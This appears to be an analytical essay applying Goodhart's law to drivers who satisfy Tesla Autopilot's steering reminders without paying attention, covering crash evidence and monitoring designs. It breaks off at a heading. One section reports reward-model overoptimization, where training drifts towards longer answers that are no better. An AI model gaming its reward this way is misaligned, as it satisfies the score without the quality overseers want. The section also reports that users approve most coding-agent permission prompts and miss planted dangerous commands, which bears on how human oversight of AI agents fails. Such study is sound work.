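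Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, traces the law to his work at the Bank of England around 1970. He had estimated how much money people would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because it could apparently manage the money supply through interest rates alone. By 1973 the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new rules, under which banks competed for deposits by offering such high interest that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The relationship held up for a narrower measure, M1. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship nearly always broke down most for the measure the central bank had chosen.

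Goodhart's law began as what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In both versions the measure stops being informative, but the goal need not suffer. People who invoke the law often make the stronger claim that chasing the measure does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse.

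In the strong sense, Goodhart's law applies to drivers only if the measure improves, or at least stays satisfied, while attention gets worse. The measure must also have tracked attention reasonably well at first, since otherwise there was no relationship to break down, and the reminders must have caused it to stop tracking attention.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator cannot act directly on its goal, *G*, so it acts on a measure, *M*, and accepts any case in which *M* reaches some threshold. A carmaker that uses a steering-torque sensor does much the same. It wants attention, but it measures turning force and accepts any driver who applies enough of it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which *M* and *G* can diverge.

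The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose the measure is the goal plus a random error:

*M* = *G* + error

Anyone who selects for a high *M* also selects for a large error. If attention and the error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, a driver who scores two units above average on the measure will typically be only one unit above average in attention. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and says this variant of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because a regulator who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for the error. In the Tesla, the error includes how a driver happens to hold the wheel, which can cause a wrong reading before any driver has learned to satisfy the reminders without paying attention.

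In the extremal variant, selection pushes the measure to unusual values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Drivers have little reason to push turning force that far, because the car requires only a slight force and more brings no benefit. The exception is the water bottle that some owners have strapped to the wheel. It can pull without a break, which no attentive person does, so a driver with a spotless record may not be touching the wheel at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds the strong form of the law in a similar situation, where extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the top scorers, higher scores then go with worse results.

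Causal Goodhart effects arise when the regulator's action changes how the measure relates to the goal. Carmakers did something close to this when they added lane centring, which made steering much weaker evidence of attention even before any driver had learned to get around the reminders. The match is imperfect because carmakers didn't add lane centring to raise drivers' steering scores.

A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone changes what the car measures without paying any more attention. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal mechanism metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes test scores. But they classify it as causal only when the regulator does it, and as adversarial when someone with different aims does.

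One adversarial type is the cobra effect, in which the regulator creates the motive through a reward or a penalty. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the person's new goal as a sum:

goal after the incentive = original goal + regulator's measure

A driver might want to finish a message and keep Autopilot running. The threat of a lockout gives him a reason to satisfy the sensor but no new reason to watch the road, so the easiest way to get everything he wants is to nudge the wheel and keep reading. Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, the adversarial one best describes minimal compliance, although "adversarial" is a harsh word for people who mostly don't think they are cheating.

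### Testing the label on the Tesla data

The Tesla trial looks like a case of Goodhart's law when escalated alerts are the measure. The number of escalated alerts fell by 64% over the month, while drivers spent more of the time around first-stage alerts looking off the road, doing secondary tasks and driving with no hands on the wheel. Anyone who saw only that number would have thought the drivers were becoming more attentive.

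How well Goodhart's law fits depends on what counts as attention. If it means time spent watching the road, attention barely changed, because most of the extra glances off the road replaced glances at the display. The data then fit only the weak form of the law, since the measure improved a great deal without a matching change in attention. The strong form fits only if the secondary tasks or the hands-off driving count as a loss of attention, which seems reasonable for a driver handling a phone but less so for one talking to a passenger.

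First-stage alerts don't fit the law, because their count still reflected how drivers behaved. It rose by 26% as drivers let go of the wheel more and did more secondary tasks. A carmaker who looked only at this count would have concluded that the drivers were less engaged in week 4 than in week 1, which the video also suggests.

The alerts became better evidence that a driver had let go of the wheel. Both hands were off at the start of about 20% of reminders in week 1 and 57% in week 4. Mueller and colleagues found a similar change around escalated alerts, where the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by an estimated 57 percentage points (confidence interval 24 to 90). If the measure had been failing, the alerts should have become less informative. But some of this improvement would have happened with any sensor, because even random alarms would coincide with hands-off driving more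 often if drivers let go more often.

Escalated alerts were also some indication of where drivers were looking. Over the whole month, the share of time drivers spent looking towards the road was 18 percentage points lower around escalated alerts than around first-stage ones. If anything, the gap seems to have widened as drivers gained experience, because this share fell by an estimated 23 points around escalated alerts and barely changed around first-stage ones. Goodhart's law would predict that the gap narrows, but so few clips of escalated alerts were usable that the fall could be due to chance.

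The best argument for calling this a case of Goodhart's law is that the two alert counts moved in opposite directions as drivers' behaviour got worse. Autopilot penalises drivers who let alerts escalate far enough, but not those who answer the first message. The count of escalated alerts fell, while the count of first alerts rose along with the bad behaviour. Something similar happened in Britain, where the Bank of England relied on broad money and that measure broke down, while M1 held up.

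This argument rests on only 72 escalated alerts. The count may also have fallen partly because attentive drivers who were already holding the wheel learned to tug it, which would have reduced false alarms and made the count a better measure of inattention.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how well the sensor tracked attention early and late in the month. They could calculate:

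*D* = share of time watching the road when the sensor is satisfied − share when it isn't

If Goodhart's law applies, *D* should start well above zero and shrink as drivers learn. If *D* was close to zero on the first day, turning force was never a good measure of attention. Mueller and colleagues coded video only around alerts, so their results don't include the first of the two values needed to calculate *D*.

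They do give an idea of the second half. In the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, the sensor had usually registered nothing for some time, yet drivers spent 77% of those seconds looking at the road, windows or mirrors. Even if drivers always looked there while the sensor was registering input, the average *D* around these alerts would have been at most 23 points. Attentive drivers also look at the display, so the real figure was probably much lower, and there was apparently little regularity to collapse.

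### The case that the reminders work as intended

A defender of the reminders could reply that they are meant to stop any one lapse from going on too long, since no reminder can keep a driver's eyes on the road every second. There is good reason to think that long lapses are the most dangerous. On this view, an escalated alert directly records a failure, because the driver has let a lapse run past the point where he should have come back to the road. A driver who learns where that point is and always returns his attention before reaching it is doing exactly what the designers wanted, in the same way that a driver who knows the speed limit and stays just below it is not gaming it.

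Mueller and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the change as a trade-off. Over the month, drivers' periods of disengagement became shorter but more frequent. The researchers consider the increase in disengagement undesirable, but also conclude that escalating reminders change behaviour both in the moment and over time.

Multiplying the alert rates by the average lengths gives a rough estimate of the trade. Per 1,000 miles, the time drivers spent with a first-stage alert showing rose from about 904 seconds in week 1 to 1,019 in week 4, while the time in escalated sequences fell from about 66 seconds to 24. Drivers therefore left the car's requests unanswered for about 8% longer in total, but in shorter stretches. That might well be a good trade if long stretches are much more dangerous than short ones.

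However, the defence assumes that a nudge ends the lapse. The car limits how long a driver can go without nudging the wheel, but this limits how long he can look away only if he looks up when he nudges. If he turns the scroll wheel twice while reading a long message, the car's records would show his one lapse as three short ones. Mueller and colleagues infer from the pattern of alerts that disengagement became briefer, but they did not time the lapses.

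The researchers' video shows little sign that first-stage alerts usually ended distraction, since drivers' glances and secondary tasks were much the same before and after an alert. But these averages include many drivers who weren't distracted when the alert appeared. A fairer test would take only the clips in which the driver was using a phone at that moment and count how often the driver put it down. The researchers could probably do this, since they coded phone use frame by frame, but they don't report it.

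The defence is also weaker when lapses are very frequent. IIHS concedes that even short lapses can be so frequent that the periods of supposed engagement between them are of little use. A driver who looks up briefly after every message stays within the limit each time but may never look long enough to understand the traffic.

Shortening Tesla's alert-free interval would have different effects under the two readings. If drivers look up when a reminder comes, halving the interval should roughly halve their longest lapses, but if they nudge the wheel without looking up, halving it would mostly double the number of nudges. Mueller and colleagues suspect that earlier alerts and faster escalation would reduce disengagement, but say this needs testing.

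It is also unclear whether the reminders caused the extra distraction. Everybody in the Tesla trial received reminders, so we can't tell how they would have behaved without them. Drivers in the Volvo and Utah trials became more distracted over time even on drives without automation, and the Tesla drivers might have become even more distracted without the reminders. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the reminders made the problem worse, as the reward does in the cobra story, where people end up with more cobras than before.

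Goodhart's law describes the drivers' incentive well, and some drivers did learn to apply turning force to the wheel without paying attention. But it is doubtful that the law describes the data, because turning force was probably a poor measure of attention before they learned this, and nobody has shown that it became a worse one.

### Reward exploitation and routine approval

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they train a system against an imperfect score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examines what happens when training pushes up the score from a reward model, which rates answers as a stand-in for their real quality. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Like a nudge of the steering wheel, the extra length satisfies the measure without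 the quality that once went with it. But a driver knows that nudging the wheel isn't the same as watching the road, while a system can drift towards long answers without understanding the difference. The driver also has a competing aim, such as finishing a message, and needs only to reach a threshold, whereas training keeps pushing the score higher. Deliberate manipulation of the score would be a closer match, but the paper treats that separately as adversarial Goodhart and considers the models in its experiments too weak to attempt it.

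People who supervise AI coding agents also learn to give a quick response that keeps the work moving. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, although they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking. An experiment provides stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have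 been less careful than usual. The comparison with drivers is also imperfect, because a careless approval can itself cause damage by letting a command run, while nudging the wheel does nothing about a stopped car ahead. Permission prompts also appear because the agent is about to act, whether or not the user is paying attention, whereas reminders are supposed to appear because the driver seems inattentive. Even so, planting a dangerous command tested whether people were actually checking, and a similar experiment on a test track could show whether drivers who have just answered a reminder are any more likely to notice a stopped car.

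## What the learned behaviour does to crash risk

A driver who nudges the wheel and goes on reading a message comes to no harm unless the car meets something it can't handle before he looks up. No published study appears to have linked the way drivers learn the reminders to crashes, so anyone who thinks it dangerous has to combine separate pieces of evidence. A rough formula helps to place them:

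crashes per mile = situations per mile that the car can't handle × chance that the driver doesn't deal with one in time

Learning to satisfy the reminders affects only the second term, and increases it if drivers then look away for longer, or at worse moments, than they otherwise would.

### How dangerous it is to look away

IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) repeats the well-known figure that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. It comes from the 100-Car Study, which recorded people's everyday driving in one part of the United States. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) found that glances totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk, while brief glances to scan the surroundings reduced it.

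In *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010) added up the time a driver looked away within six seconds, so several short glances can together exceed the two-second limit. The driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash looked away for four of the last five seconds before the crash, though no recorded glance lasted two seconds.

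The researchers compared the seconds before crashes and near-crashes with two samples of ordinary driving. One matched each event with driving by the same person in similar conditions, such as the same time of day, and the other was random. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) made the same comparisons with newer recordings, but only for rear-end crashes and near-crashes.

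| Odds ratio for more than two seconds off the road in six | Matched driving | Random driving |
|---|---|---|
| Klauer and colleagues, 2010 | 1.6 (1.3–2.0) | 2.1 (1.7–2.8) |
| National Academies | 2.1 (1.2–3.6) | 2.0 (1.2–3.2) |

The matched comparison is fairer because people who often look away may also drive badly in other ways. "Doubles" is therefore a reasonable summary, though slightly high for the original study. But most of the events were near-crashes or minor crashes, and the ratios may differ for fatal crashes.

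Even a glance shorter than two seconds can be dangerous if it is badly timed. Most crashes in the newer study followed glances this short. Typically, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and looked back too late. The best single predictor of a crash was the share of time the driver spent looking away between three seconds and one second beforehand.

It is less clear how much a brief look back at the road helps. The National Academies cite Liang and colleagues (2012), who compared 24 ways of summarising glances and found that the length of a single glance predicted crashes best. If that is right, a reminder should reduce the risk when it breaks one long look away from the road into two shorter ones, but not when the driver nudges the wheel without looking up from his phone.

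Crash risk also depends on the kind of task. In the newer study, texting multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.6 (confidence interval 2.2 to 14.5). Talking or listening on a phone cut the odds to about a tenth, though the interval was very wide and the study covered only rear-end events. The rise in secondary tasks in the Tesla trial combines phone use with conversation, so it is hard to translate into risk.

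### Whether these results apply to partial automation

All these ratios come from manual driving. In the typical rear-end crash, the car ahead slowed while the driver was looking elsewhere, and adaptive cruise control would usually have braked for the driver. Lane centring corrects the drift that a long glance would cause. A two-second glance should therefore be less dangerous in a partly automated car, as long as the automation is working.

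When the automation makes a mistake, the driver has to notice it, often with his hands off the wheel and perhaps after hundreds of miles without practice. Suppose the automation deals with nine in ten of the situations that would otherwise need the driver, but drivers become three times as likely to miss the rest. Crashes would fall by 70%. If the automation deals with only half of those situations, crashes would rise by 50%. Nobody has measured the share of situations the automation handles, or how much more often drivers miss the rest, well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

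There is better evidence that drivers take longer glances off the road. According to ScienceAlert, MIT researchers found that 22% of the off-road glances they analysed lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off. The difference is large, but it is between automated and manual driving, so it doesn't show that learning the reminders made the glances longer. In the Tesla trial, the share of time that drivers spent watching the road around first-stage alerts hardly changed over the month. The argument that the learned behaviour raises crash risk is weakest here, because drivers in that trial clearly learned to let go of the wheel sooner, and nobody has shown that this alone causes crashes when the driver is looking ahead.

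Studies that counted near-crashes give little evidence of a large increase in danger. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the report on the 120 drivers Russell and colleagues followed, recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. It found no relationship between how often these happened and how much drivers used the automation, and none of them coincided with a request to take over. But with so few events, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

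### Crash and claim rates

If partial automation made driving much safer or much more dangerous, insurance records might show it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes (HLDI, 2019). By 2021 the institute had more data and no longer found this benefit.

The 2021 analyses compared claims per insured year for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist made no further difference. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and emergency braking, and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring brought no further benefit. Adaptive cruise control may explain little of the 25% reduction,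 because BMW fitted a more capable emergency braking system to those cars.

Insurance claims include many scrapes in car parks, where nobody uses lane centring, so Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used only police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance system. A rate ratio below 1 means that the cars with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile.

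| Crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

In the first column, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less than those without it. But they also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers rarely switch the system on, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. For lane departures, better headlights are a good candidate, because the gap was largest in the dark and IIHS (2024) reported that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better-rated headlights.

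The slow roads are a useful but imperfect check, because Cicchino had only each group's total mileage, not its mileage by type of road. If people who bought ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on highways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less. Their extra highway driving would also hide some of any real benefit on highways. So the study doesn't rule out a benefit, but it gives no good reason to believe in one.

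It doesn't rule out harm from distraction either, because nobody knew whether the automation was on when a car crashed. In one Volvo trial, drivers used it for an average of only 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the software version. If *u* is the share of miles with the automation on, and *k* is the crash risk with it on relative to the risk with it off, the rate ratio for equipped cars should be:

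1 + *u*(*k* − 1)

With *u* at 10%, a system that doubled the risk whenever it was on would produce a ratio of only 1.10. The BMW result has a confidence interval that reaches 1.17, so it is compatible with such a system, and equally compatible with one that halved the risk, which would produce a ratio of 0.95. Any such ratio also combines the crashes that the automation prevents with those that inattention causes, and the two could cancel out.

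Police records also don't reliably show which drivers were distracted. In its 2026 study, IIHS linked nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes to data from safe-driving apps. The apps recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while the police recorded it in less than 1%. The app figures include phones that were only unlocked for navigation, but the police undercounted calls and phone handling nearly as severely.

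IIHS leaders have recently seemed to disagree about whether partial automation improves safety. In June 2026, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quoted Jessica Jermakian, the institute's senior vice president of vehicle research, on adaptive cruise control and lane centring: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". A month later its president, David Harkey, told WTOP (2026) that partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though in 2024 he had compared them to power windows and heated seats.

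The two statements are compatible if Jermakian was describing the data and Harkey was describing what the technology might do. Harkey cited no new results for partial automation, and both mentioned the risk of distraction. Until IIHS publishes something new, Jermakian's statement is the better guide to the evidence, though the studies that have not found a benefit largely covered early systems or could have missed one.

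### The Mountain View crash

Crash investigations can show in far more detail what a particular driver did. In the best-known case, the Mountain View crash, Autopilot steered towards a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) records that the driver got no reminder in the 15 minutes before the crash, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. In the final minute, the sensor detected no turning force 43% of the time.

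Judging by the log, he doesn't seem to have been timing his nudges. One nudge every three minutes would have prevented a reminder, but the car detected his hands three times in the final minute alone, according to the trade magazine ISHN's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. He may have been resting a hand on the wheel while he looked at the game on his phone. He had owned the car for about four months and watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, so he had plenty of opportunity to learn how the reminders worked, but there is no evidence that he was using that knowledge.

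The crash into a parked fire truck in Culver City looks more like a case of minimal compliance. Fortune (2019) reported that the car detected the driver's hands for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, or about 6% of the time. But the sensor can miss a resting hand, so his hands may have been on the wheel for longer.

The Mountain View crash is better evidence of how much attention matters, because the driver already knew about the danger. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered left on two earlier mornings, apparently at the same place. Each time, the driver's hands were on the wheel and he corrected the car within two seconds. After the second time, four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly made him hit the median again. On the day of the crash, the car seems to have made the same mistake, but he wasn't watching for it and did nothing.

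A stricter timer would probably not have saved him. He had less than six seconds from the start of the turn, and even the shorter intervals Tesla later introduced allowed ten seconds at 90 mph and a minute at 25 mph. The NTSB also cites a NHTSA finding that most crash events leave the driver less than three seconds to detect a threat and react. Reminders therefore have to work mainly by making drivers more attentive before anything goes wrong. The NTSB judged that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed to this driver's complacency. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a single crash what he would have done with better monitoring.

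Other failures made the crash worse. When the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and nobody had repaired it in the 11 days since. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

### The case that drivers stay safe

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached the much more reassuring conclusion that Autopilot drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning roughly that they noticed and handled the situations that mattered, whether or not they always watched the road. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem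 developed in 90.6% of cases and responded in good time in another 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other", and none were slow or missed responses.

This is the best direct evidence that drivers can look away from the road a lot and still supervise the car. If they can, the time they spend looking away overstates the danger, because they may look up when they need to.

The researchers found their cases by looking at disengagements, which mostly happen because the driver has taken over. A driver who failed to notice a problem while Autopilot stayed on would not appear in the sample, which partly explains why the study found no missed responses. A critical article in The Drive also noted that the dataset contained no crashes.

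Even if the count of zero failures in about 8,700 tricky situations is accurate, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 2,900. The summary reports 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, so there was about one tricky situation every 13 Autopilot miles. Drivers could therefore have missed one about every 37,500 Autopilot miles without the study detecting it. Most misses would be harmless, but crashes are rare enough that even this miss rate would matter.

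After the NTSB published its findings on the Culver City crash, Tesla told Consumer Reports that, according to its own data, drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. Tesla can draw on billions of miles of driving, far more than any academic study.

The standard objection to Tesla's crash figures is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which are safer per mile anyway. Cicchino cites 2021 figures in which interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had only 10% of the crashes, or about a third as many crashes per mile driven as other roads. A system that people used only on interstates would therefore look about three times as safe as driving on other roads even if it had no effect. When Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported.

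That adjustment can't remove every bias. For example, drivers use these systems less on curves, so some of the harder highway miles count as manual driving. And if Autopilot users did crash less, that would not show that satisfying the reminders without paying attention is harmless, because the same drivers might crash even less if they watched the road.

Drivers choose when to look away, which is a better reason for optimism. Those in the National Academies study mostly avoided looking away while they were closing on the car ahead. A driver who waits for an empty stretch of road before picking up his phone takes less risk than his total time on the phone would suggest. The study covered manual driving, but drivers of partly automated cars can also see the traffic and probably behave similarly. Choosing the moment doesn't protect them when the road ahead changes faster than they expected,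 as it did in many of the crashes.

Learning the reminders could weaken this protection if drivers begin to look away based on when the next reminder is due instead of checking that the road is clear. A driver who has just nudged the wheel knows that he won't get another reminder for a while, but not whether a fire truck is parked around the next bend. The Tesla trial's video of the road ahead might show whether people went back to their phones in heavier traffic as the month went on.

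## Reminder designs that are harder to satisfy without paying attention

A carmaker that wants to discourage minimal compliance could start by making reminders come sooner. Some simple arithmetic shows how far this would get it. Suppose a driver ignores the road for the whole alert-free interval *T*, takes *r* seconds to answer the reminder and then complies for *c* seconds before going back to his phone. The share of time he is disengaged is:

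(*T* + *r*) ÷ (*T* + *r* + *c*)

The Tesla trial gives rough values for *r* and *c*. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back, and those who let go again did so 1.6 seconds after the alert ended. The intervals in the table are hypothetical.

| Alert-free interval | Longest lapse | Share of time disengaged | Reminders per hour |
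|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 62.6 seconds | 98% | 56 |
| 30 seconds | 32.6 seconds | 95% | 105 |
| 10 seconds | 12.6 seconds | 89% | 254 |
| 5 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 83% | 391 |

Cutting the reminder interval from 30 seconds to 10 makes each lapse much shorter. At 65 mph, the driver travels about 1,200 feet without paying attention to the road, instead of 3,100. But the total time spent disengaged barely falls, and the driver gets more than twice as many reminders.

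These figures are the limit for a driver who exploits the reminders as fully as possible, and nobody has observed anyone driving like this for an hour. The values of *r* and *c* also describe what drivers do with their hands, which is weak evidence of attention. The 1.6-second figure comes only from the 37% of clips in which both hands came off the wheel again within ten seconds, so in most clips the driver complied for longer.

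In the formula, the length of compliance matters more than the interval. If the car could make the driver pay attention for 10 seconds after each reminder instead of 1.6, he could be disengaged 56% of the time with a 10-second interval, down from 89%. A steering-torque sensor can't enforce this, because a hand hanging from the wheel would satisfy it for the full 10 seconds. A camera could at least check that he kept looking ahead.

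### Irregular intervals

If the interval before each reminder varied at random, drivers could not learn when the next one was due, so it would be harder for them to act before it came.

Varying the interval would do almost nothing about drivers who wait for the reminder, as most of the Tesla drivers seem to have done. For them, the average interval replaces *T* in the formula, so an interval that varies evenly between 10 and 50 seconds allows the same 95% as a fixed interval of 30 seconds. The silent message carries no penalty and serves as their cue. Tesla's intervals already varied with speed and traffic, and drivers still adapted.

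Irregular intervals could work if the first reminder carried a penalty, for example if the car counted every silent message towards a lockout. Drivers would then want to prevent the message, which they could do only by nudging the wheel often or holding it properly. The rats in Sidman's basic procedure had no signal to wait for, and they learned to act early in much the same way. But with a sensor that gives about half of its first reminders to people who are already touching the wheel, this rule would punish many drivers who had done nothing wrong.

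### Faster escalation and penalties

Escalating faster mainly affects drivers who miss or ignore the first message. In the Tesla trial, drivers did so in only 2% of reminder sequences, though these probably included some of the longest lapses. Drivers who already answer within three seconds would hardly notice the change. Even if they answered instantly, a 10-second interval would allow them to be disengaged 86% of the time.

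Reminders can escalate faster if they skip the silent stage. In track experiments that NHTSA published in 2015, the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included something other than a visual signal. A sound would reach a driver who is looking at his phone, and he would no longer have to glance at the car's screen to notice a reminder. It would also annoy attentive drivers who got a reminder by mistake.

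The best evidence on penalties comes from Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017). *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving* describes their test of 25 drivers in a prototype car on a closed track. An earlier study for NHTSA had used an incomplete version of the warnings, so they added consequences for drivers who failed to respond. Compliance with the car's prompts and alerts rose substantially. They also examined how drivers responded when the car unexpectedly drifted in its lane.

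This and the fall in lockouts during the Tesla trial suggest that penalties change what drivers do. But a penalty for not responding helps only to the extent that drivers must pay attention to give a response the car accepts. Some people did not respond even when they faced a penalty. Mueller and colleagues cite the track study as evidence that some drivers stay disengaged long enough to trigger a car's last-resort measures.

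### Rules that depend on the driver's record

A car could also become stricter with drivers who keep needing reminders. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as a speculative idea for testing, that it might take account of four things within a trip:

- how often the driver has had reminders
- how far they escalated
- what the driver did after each one ended
- how long ago the last one was

The advantage is that careful drivers would keep a lenient system while the others got a stricter one. How well this works depends on what the car tightens. Suppose it starts with a 30-second interval and shortens it after every reminder until it reaches 5 seconds. By the formula, a driver who exploits the system fully would go from being disengaged 95% of the time to 83%, a small improvement for so many reminders.

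The third item on the list is more promising because it deals with minimal compliance directly. If the car detects that the driver has let go of the wheel 1.6 seconds after an alert, it could repeat the alert immediately, or keep the next one on until he has held the wheel and looked ahead for ten seconds. That would lengthen *c*, the part of the formula with the most room for improvement.

Short trips are a problem for any rule of this kind. The Tesla drivers received about three reminders on a typical trip, so a record that restarted with each trip would have had little in it by the time they parked. Keeping the record for a week would solve this, but it would also keep the sensor's mistakes. A driver who watches the road but holds the wheel lightly could end up permanently on the strictest setting.

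### Limits on total time looking away

Another design adds up all the time the driver spends looking away. Suppose the car allows no more than 10 seconds in any 30. However the driver divides up his glances, he can look away for at most 33% of the trip without triggering an alert. If he keeps looking away for another 2.6 seconds after each alert, the total could reach 42%. Both figures are far below the 89% that a 10-second timer allows.

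The cap of 10 seconds looking away in any 30-second period works only if a brief look at the road doesn't reset the count. Once the driver has used up his 10 seconds, he has to watch the road until some of his earlier glances away are more than 30 seconds old, and the car has to repeat the alert if he looks away before then. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, considers repeated short looks away as well as single long ones.

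AttenD, an algorithm published in 2013, does something similar with a buffer of time. According to *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023), it treats frequent glances away from the "Field Relevant for Driving" as a sign of distraction and warns the driver when the buffer reaches zero. In the standard version, the buffer holds two seconds. It drains while the driver looks away and refills at the same rate when he looks back, after a delay of 0.1 seconds. To avoid every warning, a driver therefore has to watch the road slightly more than half the time. A 0.2-second glance at the road restores only 0.1 seconds, whereas in Ford's BlueCruise it usually restored the full five seconds.

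In the San Antonio crash, even if the driver's buffer had been full five seconds before impact, his looks at the screen would have emptied it with 2.3 seconds left, which is probably too late to stop at 75 mph. A limit of 10 seconds looking away in 30 would have acted sooner. He had looked away for at least five seconds before each of his two alerts, so he would have had no allowance left by the second, eight seconds before impact. His next glance at the screen came at least five seconds before impact and would have set off another alert, with about 550 feet still to go. He might still not have looked up for long enough to see the stopped car.

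There is also evidence against adding glances up. Using data from the 100-Car Study, Liang and colleagues found that the length of a single glance predicted crashes best. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), their work also indicated that combining glances over longer periods weakens the prediction.

That is a fair reason to keep a limit on single glances, but a weaker reason to reject a limit on the total time spent looking away, because drivers in the 100-Car Study had ordinary cars with no timer to satisfy. The length of a single glance may predict crashes best among drivers who have no reason to shorten it. Once a car uses that length to decide when to sound an alert, drivers can avoid the alert by splitting one long look into several shorter ones. A limit on the total makes splitting less effective. Having both limits seems sensible, although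 nobody appears to have followed drivers for weeks under such a rule.

### Questions about the road

The car could also ask for something the driver can provide only by paying attention. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University tested this in a driving simulator, as the university's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes. The car beeped and displayed a question, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 mph or whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance.

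In the first experiment, 24 people went on six simulated drives, during which they could do other things. On some drives they were asked about the road, on others about everyday life, such as whether they had eaten breakfast, and on the rest they were asked nothing. They had to take over from the automation during every drive, and they did this best when they had been answering questions about the road. The everyday questions also helped, which the researchers attribute to relieving boredom.

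In the second experiment, 24 other people did the same drives but could earn money by solving anagrams on a phone. They performed worse overall, and the questions made almost no difference. *Driving engagement in partially automated driving*, Bai's summary of the work, reports that in the first experiment the questions about the road reduced crashes and the time people spent on other tasks.

The questions worked for people who were bored or mildly distracted but failed for those absorbed in something rewarding. A driver who nudges the wheel so that he can finish a message is more like the second group. Questions might work better with a penalty for wrong answers, but neither account of the experiments mentions one.

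Even with a penalty, the questions would have to be hard to guess. The speed limit is usually the same as it was a minute ago, so a driver who always answers "yes" would often be right. The car can also only check answers against data it already has. It could ask about the speed limit or the colour of the car ahead, but not about a stopped fire truck that its sensors had missed, which is the kind of hazard the driver most needs to notice. Spoken questions would be better than questions on a screen, which take the driver's eyes off the road.

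### What the IIHS ratings test

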